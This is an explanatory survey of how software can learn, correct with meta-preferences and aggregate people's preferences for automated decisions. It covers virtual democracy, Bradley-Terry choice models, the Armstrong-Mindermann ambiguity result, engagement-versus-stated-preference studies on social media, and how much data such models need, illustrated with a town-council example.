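# Modelling and aggregating human preferences and meta-preferences for automated decisions

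## The idea of letting a learned model of preferences decide

Researchers have proposed that software should learn people's preferences from what they do and say, and then make decisions on their behalf. The proposals come from computer science, social choice theory (the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision) and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people want them to). Some researchers wanted to allocate donated food or match kidney donors with patients, while others wanted to specify the goals of an AI system far more capable than any human.

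A town council might have enough money to build only one of a bus shelter, a cycle lane or a playground. It could hold a vote, or it could use software that predicts how each resident would rank the three and makes a choice based on those predictions.

The usual reason for predicting people's preferences rather than asking for them is that few people answer. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) reports that only 8% of eligible voters took part when Madrid let its citizens vote electronically on the renovation of one of its main squares. César Hidalgo, in *Augmented Democracy*, cites Senador Virtual, a Chilean project that puts questions about Senate bills to the public and after more than a decade still draws only a few thousand votes per bill. He thinks people lack time and attention rather than means of communication, so a better voting app would not help much, and more frequent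 ballots would spread the same few participants more thinly. That seems plausible, but low turnout also carries information, because some non-voters do not mind which project wins. A model that fills in their rankings has to estimate that indifference too.

### Preferences, and preferences about preferences

A preference here means a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another. A revealed preference is inferred from what a person does, while a stated preference is one the person reports when asked. The two can conflict. A resident called Ruth drives to work every day and has never hired a bicycle, which suggests that she has little use for a cycle lane, yet she put the cycle lane first in the council's survey. Neither preference is obviously the real one. She may have wanted to look public-spirited in the survey, or she may drive only because the road frightens her without a lane,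 in which case her driving is no evidence against the lane.

Ruth also wishes she were the kind of person who cycled. This is a meta-preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to have, or about how one's preferences should be weighed or combined. She can hold it and still want the car on a wet Monday. It gives the software a reason to give more weight to her wish for the lane and less to her habit, though it is hard to determine how much.

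A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Ruth's might give the lane 10, the shelter 8 and the playground 1. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 would produce the same ranking, but they would not show that she would hardly mind getting the shelter instead of the lane. That matters when the council has to weigh her disappointment against somebody else's.

The council still has to get from many rankings to one project. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or decision, and the choice of rule can change the winner. Say the town has 100 residents:

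- 40 rank the shelter first, then the lane, then the playground;
- 35 rank the playground first, then the lane, then the shelter;
- 25 rank the lane first, then the playground, then the shelter.

If the option with the most first choices wins, the town gets a shelter. But 60 residents prefer the lane to the shelter, and 65 prefer the lane to the playground, so a rule that compares the options two at a time picks the lane, which had the fewest first choices. Even if the software predicted all hundred rankings perfectly, the council would still have to choose between these rules. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, distinguishes social welfare functions, which produce a full ranking, from social choice functions, which only pick a winner. The town needs only a winner, unless there might be enough money to fund the runner-up too.

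### From data to decision

The process goes from the residents' lives to the building contract in six stages: collecting data, modelling each person, correcting the models using meta-preferences, updating them, combining them across people, and making the decision.

Hidalgo divides the data into active and passive. People supply active data on purpose, by filling in questionnaires or by telling the software that it has predicted their vote wrongly. They generate passive data incidentally, through what they read, buy and post. For the town, passive data might be bus-card records. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used only active data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They kept the questions simple by having each participant compare two options at a time, and the method needs perhaps a few dozen comparisons per person.

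A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which options a given person would prefer. A list of Ruth's past answers can't serve as one, because the council will eventually consider something that nobody has asked her about. Noothigattu and colleagues handled such cases by describing every option by its features. Their options were the possible outcomes when a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash, so the features included the number and age of the victims. The town would describe a project by its cost, its distance from Ruth's home and the people it serves. The software estimates from her comparisons how much each feature matters to her, and it can then rank a new proposal, such as a skate park.

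Such a model gives the probability that a person prefers one option to another. In the version that Noothigattu and colleagues used, each option *x* has a typical utility μ(*x*) for the person, and its utility on any given occasion varies randomly around that value, following a normal distribution with variance ½. The difference between two options' utilities then has variance 1, so the probability that the person prefers *a* to *b* is Φ(μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Ruth's typical utility for the lane is half a unit above her typical utility for the shelter, the model gives a probability of about 69% that she prefers the lane.

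The next stage, correction by meta-preferences, differs from correcting a mistake. Suppose the software predicts that Ruth will vote for the playground and she replies that she would not. Her reply corrects the prediction and gives the software more data. If the software predicts that she will go on driving to work, and she does, the prediction is right, but she may still not want her driving to count for much when the council decides what to build. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, whose 2019 research agenda treats this stage most fully, lets meta-preferences raise or lower the weight of the ordinary preferences beneath them. The four steps that Noothigattu and colleagues set out (data collection, learning, summarisation, aggregation) include no such adjustment and take a voter's comparisons as given.

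People's preferences also change. Ruth may become interested in playgrounds after having a child. Armstrong's utility function describes a person at one moment, or over a short interval around it, so a system that relied on it for years would have to keep rebuilding it. Hidalgo asks whether the preferences people communicate should have an expiry date. Grandi imagines a "voting avatar", a program that votes on a citizen's behalf. It would keep learning from the votes she casts herself every month and from arguments with her about decisions she thinks it got wrong.

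Designers can combine people's preferences once in advance or separately for each decision. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) contrasts these approaches. The first merges everyone's scoring formulas into one collective formula, which then decides every case. The second predicts each person's preferences for each decision and puts those predictions to a vote. The town would treat similar projects alike from year to year if it used a single formula, but might not if it held a new vote each time, because the winning majority can consist of different residents and there may be no single formula that reproduces the results. Noothigattu and colleagues summarise the individual models into one model in advance, which makes the calculation quick when a dilemma arises. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* instead aggregates the individual predictions when each decision is made.

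Two limits apply to the decision itself. The first is that the systems choose from a list that somebody else has written. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) points out that earlier work of this type, on autonomous vehicles, food rescue and kidney exchange, predicted preferences over a fixed set of alternatives and did not generate new ones. A model of residents' views on shelters, lanes and playgrounds will not show whether most of them would rather have had the library open on Sundays. The second limit is on how much authority the model's answer has. Noothigattu and colleagues would consult the model only if no technical measure could avoid the dilemma and no legal constraint could settle it. Hidalgo wants trials to be unofficial and non-binding, with predictions that show how much support a bill would have had among the users. A council could likewise treat the software's answer as an instruction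 to the builders or as advice to consider at its next meeting.

### Where the proposals came from

Aron Vallinder wrote *Preferences*, an undated abstract and outline for a dissertation, while he was a student at Lund University. In it he asks how to determine a person's preferences, how to extrapolate from those to the preferences the person would have with full information, and how to aggregate different people's fully informed preferences if they still conflict. With machine superintelligence in mind, he takes up a group of philosophical theories according to which what is good for someone depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts.

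Vallinder's middle question, about extrapolation, has no exact counterpart among the six stages. Meta-preferences are wishes that Ruth already has, whereas extrapolation is about what she would want after learning, say, how many people wait for the bus in the rain and how many cyclists the road injures each year. This raises a problem of identity, and Vallinder asks in what sense the fully informed preferences are still hers. He also notes that some methods of extrapolation would leave people's preferences more coherent than others would, so the method a designer picks for individuals affects how much the aggregation rule still has to resolve. He therefore asks whether any one aggregation procedure is feasible for every method of extrapolation. He proposes to judge the methods by whether anyone could carry them out and whether the results would be ethically desirable.

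The approach now called virtual democracy began with the paper on self-driving cars that Noothigattu and colleagues presented at a conference in 2018. In this approach, a model predicts each person's vote and a voting rule combines the predictions. Ethicists have debated ethical principles for centuries without settling them, so there is no agreed set to program into a machine. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore propose aggregating people's judgements about particular dilemmas instead.

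Hidalgo dates his idea of augmented democracy to a conversation in Santiago de Chile on 11 January 2018 with two friends and a newspaper editor who were worried about the future of democracy. Each citizen would have a digital twin, a term he uses loosely for any personalised software representation of a person, including the one Netflix uses to recommend films. In current research, the term usually means a language model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, places the idea between representative and direct democracy. Parties offer bundles of policies, so a voter who prefers one party's policy on buses and another's on taxes has to choose between the bundles. A twin could represent the voter's view on each policy separately. Hidalgo describes the range of possible designs as a dial.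 At one setting, every twin would copy the vote of its owner's elected representative, and the outcome would be the same as today's.

Armstrong's 2019 agenda aims to synthesise one person's preferences and meta-preferences into a single utility function. It leaves open how to combine different people's functions, though Armstrong remarks that one could weight them somehow and add them up. According to the summary of the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, the AI itself would do most of the inference, while humans would supply the definitions and assumptions. In 2020, Sammy Martin tried to join the individual and collective halves of the problem. He suggested training a proxy agent on each person's preferences and having the proxies vote repeatedly until they converge.

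### The ambitious aim and the modest one

Armstrong and the imaginary town council have very different aims. Armstrong wants a utility function that a very powerful AI could safely pursue in situations no human has ever faced. It would have to cover everything the person cares about, because the AI might sacrifice anything it left out. He says human preferences are very far from being a utility function, but he chose one because he expects utility functions to stay stable when an AI modifies itself, and because they transfer easily from one agent or situation to another. When he published the agenda, he put the chance that it would lead to safe AI at 10% or somewhat more, and the chance that some of its ideas would prove very useful to other methods at 95%.

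The council needs much less from its model, which has to predict how residents would rank a few familiar projects. The council can check the predictions by asking residents, and a wrong one might put a bus shelter in the wrong place. A hospital that uses software to allocate beds or staff has more at stake, but it too has a limited range of options and works with people who can object.

The two aims share a way of thinking, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) states as two theses: an AI system aligned with one person should act to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and alignment with several people means aggregating their preferences. The aims differ in how much of a person the model has to capture. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, makes a related distinction between "ambitious" and "narrow" value learning. In the narrow approach, a machine learns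 enough about what someone is trying to do to help them, and it only needs to handle their inconsistencies as well as a human assistant would. He doubts that anyone knows how to do the ambitious version, even with unlimited computing power.

Many researchers concluded from this that work on aggregation was premature. There seemed little point in arguing over how to combine the preferences of a thousand people if nobody could reliably infer those of one. Martin disagreed. An AI that ran a hospital, or that had to trade off the wishes of a hundred people, would need a sensible and stable way of combining preferences even if nobody ever built a machine to govern the world. He also thought that a preference learner developed for one person might go wrong when applied to a group, because it would face situations unlike those in its training. And he thought the need might come soon. He was writing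 shortly after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had led some people to think that powerful AI was closer than they had assumed. If it was, designers would have to aggregate preferences with something like the deep learning they already had.

Later work has supported that argument fairly well, at least at the scale of towns and ballots. Gudiño-Rosero has since built language-model twins of Brazilian citizens and tested how well they predict both individual and collective views on policy, although no one has solved the problem of inference in the form that worried Christiano. Another reason to work on the two problems together, independent of Martin's argument, is that an aggregation rule that works well on people's true preferences may work badly on slightly mistaken predictions of them. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* therefore looks for voting rules whose result on the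 noisy predictions is likely to match their result on the real preferences. To apply that test, a designer has to know what sort of errors the individual models make.

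## Inferring a person's preferences from behaviour

The usual way to turn choices into utilities is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*) are a person's utilities for two options, the probability that the person picks *a* is

P(*a* over *b*) = exp(*u*(*a*)) / [exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)))].

Dividing the probability of picking *a* by the probability of picking *b* gives exp(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)), so the utility gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose the council asks a resident called Omar to choose between the shelter and the lane ten times, and he picks the shelter eight times. The odds are 8 to 2, or 4, so the gap is ln 4, about 1.39. Only the gap is meaningful, since adding 5 to both utilities doesn't change the probability.

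The formula differs from the normal-distribution model that Noothigattu and colleagues used for self-driving cars only in the distribution of the random term added to a person's typical utility. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) explains that a normally distributed term gives the older model, which dates from 1927, while a term with a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) gives Bradley and Terry's. On the normal model's scale, Omar's 80% would correspond to a gap of 0.84. The random term can represent Omar's changing moods or, when a developer fits one model to many people, the differences between them.

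Chatbot developers use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of answers and a model learns from these comparisons to score answers. *From Weights to Words* (2026) applies the formula to moral dilemmas. A language encoder turns each dilemma and possible action into a list of numerical features φ, and the action's utility is the weighted sum θ·φ, where the weights θ are learned.

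### What the formula assumes

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each option one number, which stays the same whatever the other options are. It also makes odds multiply. If Omar picks the shelter over the lane at 4 to 1, and the lane over the playground at 3 to 1, the formula implies that he picks the shelter over the playground at 12 to 1, or about 92% of the time. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a choice axiom, under which adding an option never changes the odds between two existing options. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that anyone who obeys the axiom across three or more options also follows the Bradley-Terry formula. This is a good argument for the formula if people obey the axiom.

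People's choices often don't fit the axiom. Suppose the council adds a second cycle lane, on the next street, which Omar likes exactly as much as the first. The formula now gives the shelter four chances in six, so its predicted share of his choices drops from 80% to 67%. But he would probably still pick the shelter eight times in ten and divide the other two between the lanes. Now suppose the council instead adds a second shelter at the same price, with no seats. Under the axiom, a new option can only take choices away from the others. In many experiments with such decoys, though, people have moved towards the option that is plainly better than the decoy, so Omar might pick the good shelter more often than before. Psychologists call these context effects. Software that ignores them will wrongly attribute some effects of the list to Omar's tastes.

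Cognitive scientists have models that reproduce context effects, but fitting them takes too much computation for ordinary preference learning. In *Preference learning of latent decision utilities with a human-like model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a faster approximation of one such model and extended it to choices the original could not explain. On large-scale human data, they report "significantly" better inferences than existing variants of Bradley-Terry gave, though that word does not specify the size of the gain. They report this improvement both for fixed sets of answers and for answers to questions that the software chose as it went along.

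The gain reported by Cousins and colleagues depends a great deal on what their model is compared with. They used judgements from two earlier studies, with 15 and 40 participants, in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should get a kidney. Their model first simplifies each feature as the person seems to, then combines the simplified features. For example, some participants cared whether a patient had any dependents but ignored how many. They fitted a separate model to each participant on 70% of that person's choices, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times. In the larger study, their best version predicted 90% of the held-out choices, compared with 78% for Bradley-Terry.

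But ordinary logistic regression reached 89%, and logistic regression on the patients' features is itself a Bradley-Terry model with a linear utility. So most of the 12 points seem to come from how the researchers set up the baseline. The psychology appears to have added about one point, and the standard deviation was five or six. In the smaller study, all three methods reached 90%.

The new model describes people better. For one participant, it found that extra years of life counted only for patients with no dependents, and that the step from no dependents to one mattered much more than the step from one to two. Logistic regression captured neither pattern, but it predicted that participant's choices almost as well, with 76% accuracy against the new model's 78%. A council forecasting choices between familiar projects would therefore lose little accuracy by using logistic regression. It could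 lose more on an unusual project, where a threshold and a straight line lead to different predictions.

Inferring preferences from choices also requires an assumption about what people are comparing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) keeps the exponential formula but replaces the value of what happened with regret, meaning how far a stretch of behaviour fell short of the best available. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins gets a good outcome from a poor decision, so whether a person prefers this to keeping the money depends on which of the two they are judging. The paper suggests that people can judge either way, and that training or the design of the questions can influence which they do. The same answers yield different utilities depending on which quantity the designer assumes people are comparing.

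*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) adds two more ways that people depart from the simple picture. They may be unable to tell options apart when the utilities are close, and one person may have several conflicting utilities. A modeller can represent the first as a minimum noticeable gap in utility. The second is harder because somebody has to decide which utilities the software should serve.

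### One behaviour, several sets of preferences

All these models assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine could infer without that assumption. They modelled a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. An observer has to work out both parts from the behaviour alone.

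Take Ruth, who drives to work every day. At least three pairs of planner and reward function fit her behaviour exactly:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What a helper would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for driving, 0 for anything else | Keep the road clear for her car |
| Anti-rational | Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for driving, 0 for anything else | Get her out of the car |
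| Fixed habit | Drives whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to her |

A friend would give a different explanation, perhaps that Ruth would like to cycle but the road frightens her. That also fits her behaviour. Any reward function can be made to fit, because one can always define a planner that ignores it and produces what Ruth actually does.

The Bradley-Terry formula has the same ambiguity. If Omar instead liked the lane more by 1.39, but tended to pick the option he liked less, the formula would still give an 80% chance that he picks the shelter.

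Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would not help. This makes the problem worse than the two ambiguities already known in inverse reinforcement learning (the inference of reward functions from behaviour). One is harmless, because multiplying all the rewards by ten changes no decision. The other arises when several reward functions explain what a rational person does in one environment, and watching the person in more environments resolves it. Neither of these facts helps when the person's rationality is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is without a further assumption.

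The possible loss of reward is large. A policy's regret is the difference between the highest reward possible and the reward the policy earns. A result borrowed from Tom Everitt and colleagues' work on machines that receive corrupted reward signals implies that, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits all its observations would make its regret at least half of the worst regret possible.

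Software can still predict what Ruth will do, because every pair in the table gives the same predictions. But which pair is right matters when the software acts on what she wants. The problem is fairly mild for a council that predicts votes and counts them, since it only has to assume that people vote for what they want. It is much more serious for an AI that reorganises the town's transport based on residents' journeys.

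### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and argue that preferring simplicity in this sense favours the wrong explanations. It may therefore not rule out the anti-rational Ruth, even though she looks contrived.

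If the shortest program that reproduces Ruth's behaviour has 1,000 lines, no planner and reward function that fit her behaviour can be much shorter in total, because adding one line that applies the planner to the reward turns them into such a program. The fixed-habit explanation consists of those 1,000 lines plus a reward of zero. The rational explanation in the table needs a few more lines to assign a reward of 1 to whatever the program does and to pick the action with the highest reward. The anti-rational explanation adds two minus signs to the rational one, so all three are about as short as an explanation can be.

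The friend's explanation is probably longer, because it contains facts about Ruth's mistakes that can't be inferred from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. In one experiment the number came from participants' social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the strength of each such bias in each situation. It would also require a decision about what counts as a bias, which people disagree about. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of a famous puzzle about gambling, some participants changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument.

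Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the case is a conjecture. To prove that the reasonable explanation is complex, they would first have to define "reasonable", which would come close to solving the original problem. They also note that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, but this evidence is only suggestive.

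The result about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. However long the reasonable explanation is, we can reverse its reward function and make its planner reverse whatever reward it receives. The behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly longer. So even if Ruth's true preferences had a very short description, their exact opposite would have one too.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number take little code. This restriction seems fair, because choosing a language with the right answer built in would already assume that answer. Counting running time as well as length does not make the simplicity criterion work either, since the habit explanation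 runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three explanations in the table, but using the habit explanation for some situations and the rational one for the rest could still meet the requirement.

### People who act against their own wishes

A designer could reasonably ignore rival explanations as strange as the anti-rational planner, but more ordinary ones cause trouble in practice. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who goes by behaviour will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. If the guest had eaten salad instead, refilling the bowl would probably be right.

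Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to online platforms, where a person looks at one item after another. System 2, the deliberate part of the person, gets an average value *v* from each item while its interest lasts, and could get *W* by spending the same time on something else. After each item, its interest continues with probability *q*. System 1, the impulsive part, finds each item tempting with probability *p*, and the person then goes straight to the next item whether or not system 2 wants to. They call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

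A visit then has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the person looks at 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Afterwards impulse keeps the person there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W*. Adding the two phases gives

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the expected utility is negative, the person does not visit at all. With *v* = 3 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

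| Content | *p* | *q* | Items viewed | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive appeal | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Some impulsive appeal | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 9 |
| Strong impulsive appeal | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will accept | 0.909 | 0.8 | 15 | 0 |
| No impulsive appeal, longer interest | 0 | 0.933 | 15 | 30 |

The last two rows have the same average visit length, but the user gets nothing from the visit in one and three times as much as at the start in the other. A platform that sees only average visit length cannot distinguish them, even if it wants to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only *p*, the content that maximises viewing gives users zero utility. If the platform pushes *p* any further, its most engaged users suddenly leave.

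In the model, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Engagement can be a poor guide even when impulse plays no part, since a long series of instructional videos may hold people's attention longer than one short video that would have answered their question. The platform has to know which sort of content it has, and it can't tell this from viewing times alone.

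Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences. Most people would probably agree about the crisps, but the modellers still made a choice, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say somebody has to make. A different modeller could treat system 1 as the real person and system 2 as a source of nagging guilt.

### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured how far the two kinds of preference diverge on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each user, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether the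 user would reply, retweet, linger and so on. Participants saw both sets in one random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

Across all tweets, participants rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets they rated it lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17). These comparisons were preregistered. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed, so for political tweets, people's stated preferences conflicted with what their time on the site suggested.

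These differences are modest, and the overall result slightly favours the algorithm, so the experiment does not show that engagement is uninformative about what people want. The experiment compared stated wishes with the output of Twitter's algorithm, which combines predictions of ten types of engagement using weights that Twitter chose. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect Twitter's choices and prediction errors rather than a conflict between users' wishes and their behaviour.

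Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the basic values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) reported with the values expressed in posts from accounts they chose to follow. They used a language model to label the values in the posts, then calculated a rank correlation for each person, where −1 means opposite orderings and 1 means identical ones. The posts matched people's stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts, the correlation was −0.15. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats but a very small positive one for Republicans.

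Likes and reposts correlated with people's stated values in both parties (0.22 to 0.41), but replies barely did (0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats), presumably because people often reply to argue. X's ranking can still give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence about replies is thin. They made up only 6.8% of engagement, so the labelled data, which covered 961 actions by 149 people, would include about 65 replies if that share held there. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that "what people do" is too coarse a category, so someone has to decide what a reply means before counting it for or against anything.

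Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. This part of the work was exploratory, and the algorithm had picked about half of the available tweets, so a larger pool might have contained civil tweets from the other side. Even so, people may sincerely want a feed that makes their own party look good.

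### Choosing among the explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem is still worth pursuing despite their result. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A designer can put such assumptions into software, and the question is how strong they need to be.

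The most common assumption is noisy rationality, which means that the better an option is for someone, the more often that person picks it. The Bradley-Terry formula expresses this assumption. Assuming noisy rationality rules out the anti-rational and habit explanations, but it also turns every consistent mistake into a preference. If Ruth takes the slow road each morning because nobody has told her about the shortcut, the software will infer that she likes the slow road, and each further morning will strengthen that inference.

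Weaker assumptions are sometimes enough to infer preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, and claims to identify their exact preferences even when they decide suboptimally. For example, an engineer deciding whether to close a footbridge can err by closing a safe one or by leaving a dangerous one open. If she closes it whenever the chance of collapse exceeds 5%, she is treating a missed danger as 19 times as bad as a needless closure. Only borderline cases reveal this ratio, since everyone would decide the obvious ones the same way. The result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the method assumes that preferences are a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. That assumption rules out an engineer who wants bridges to collapse, and leaves only the size of the ratio to be inferred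 from behaviour.

Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. In a particular hand, both motives can lead her to call his bet, so the call alone doesn't reveal which one she has. If she is calculating the odds from the cards, she probably wants the money. If she is reading Bob's manner and calls when she expects to lose, she probably wants to flatter him. But an observer must still know which events in her brain stand for cards, winning and Bob, and working that out requires further assumptions. Armstrong's later research agenda starts from the comparisons people make in their own mental models, which he calls partial preferences, and he takes it as a normative assumption that these count.

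The obvious remedy is to ask people. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform can learn a lot by asking users how many items they had wanted to view. In the fourth row of the table above, users would answer 5 on average, having viewed 15, and in the fifth row they would answer 15. Platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks, but they need only enough answers to learn which kind of content they have. They can then decide how far to trust the clicks.

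The impossibility argument also applies to stated preferences, because ticking a box is behaviour. An anti-rational Ruth would put the cycle lane first in the survey because she hated it. To rule this out, the council has to assume that people usually try to answer truthfully and know roughly what they want. That is easier to accept than the assumption that people always act on their preferences, but it is still false often enough to matter. The order of the questions can change people's answers about their own values, and some people answer to look good. When Ruth's survey answer and her driving disagree, the council also needs a rule for how much each should count, and it cannot get that rule from either source of data.

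The remaining approach is to learn a person's biases along with their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. This works if the designer has listed the right biases. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a more ambitious method as promising. It starts with a planner that is close to noisily rational and lets it adapt to fit the behaviour of someone who errs systematically. The starting point is then the normative assumption. The planner could still drift to the anti-rational explanation, which fits the data equally well, so the method depends on the learning process stopping at a sensible explanation near the starting point.

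Cousins and colleagues' kidney model has a smaller version of this problem. It learned that one participant treated any number of dependents above zero as nearly the same. The participant may believe that having dependents matters morally but their number does not, or may have used a shortcut that they would drop after a moment's thought. Both explanations would fit the recorded choices equally well, but a hospital that wanted to respect the participant's values would copy the moral view and correct the shortcut.

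A modeller can also train the planner on tasks where the person's aim is already known. If Ruth says she is driving to the station, and the modeller accepts this, the software can treat her wrong turnings as mistakes and learn what kind she makes. It can then allow for similar mistakes on journeys whose purpose it doesn't know. This avoids the impossibility result by assuming the person's aim in some cases and applying what the software learns there to others. Whether this works depends on how similar the cases are. Ruth's mistakes at junctions may have little to do with why she has never bought a bicycle.

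## How much data the model needs

Once a designer has decided what counts as a preference, the software still needs enough data to estimate it. Each kind of data leaves something out:

| Data | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases and clicks | What people do with their own money and time, on thousands of occasions | Their reasons, and options they never saw or could not afford |
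| Pairwise choices | How people trade one feature against another | Features the designer left out, and the pressure of real consequences |
| Surveys | Opinions on things people have had no chance to do | Issues nobody asked about, and answers people would be embarrassed to give |
| Interviews | Reasons, exceptions and concerns the designer had not thought of | Numbers that the software can compare directly |
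| Personal text | Interests and habits of thought, at no effort to the writer | Whatever people don't write about |

Economists have traditionally trusted purchases most as evidence of what people prefer. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli, 2025) traces this view to Paul Samuelson's 1938 theory of revealed preference. But a resident may never take taxis because they cost too much, or buses because the nearest stop is too far away.

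Personal text is an attractive source of data because much of it already exists. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a ranking model that receives a profile of a person's content and none of their comparisons. But most people have written much less than such a method could use. *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, a proposal for better interviews, points out that language models often have detailed information about prolific online authors but about almost nobody else.

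### Thirteen answers and four hundred

Suppose a resident called Lena would pick the shelter over the lane 70% of the time. If the council asks her *n* times and counts her answers, the standard error of the resulting percentage (its typical distance from the truth) is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*).

With 13 answers the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 45% and 95%. There is a 6% chance that most of her answers favour the lane. With 400 answers the standard error is about 2 points, and the likely range shrinks to between 65% and 75%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

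On the Bradley-Terry scale, Lena's true utility gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. An estimate from 13 answers has a standard error of about 0.6, and an estimate from 400 has a standard error of about 0.1. The council would therefore have a fair idea of which project she prefers long before it knew how strongly she prefers it.

Lena is unlikely to answer the same question 400 times, and if she did, she would remember her earlier answers. Real systems ask about different cases and estimate how much each feature matters, which leaves fewer answers for each estimate. The Moral Machine website, which supplied the self-driving-car judgements in Noothigattu and colleagues' work, shows a visitor 13 dilemmas per session. Their model has 23 features, so one session gives fewer answers than there are weights to estimate.

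### Why features are expensive

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study models in which an option's utility is a weighted sum of *d* features. They measure error by taking the difference between the estimated and the true utility gap for each pair in the data, squaring it, and averaging over the pairs. After *n* comparisons, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to

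*d* / *n*.

The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to the number of features, so going from 10 features to 50 takes five times as many. Letting people choose from larger sets of options doesn't avoid this. For a model that gives each option its own score, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) finds the same *d*/*n* scaling whether people choose from two options or several, with only the constant factor changing.

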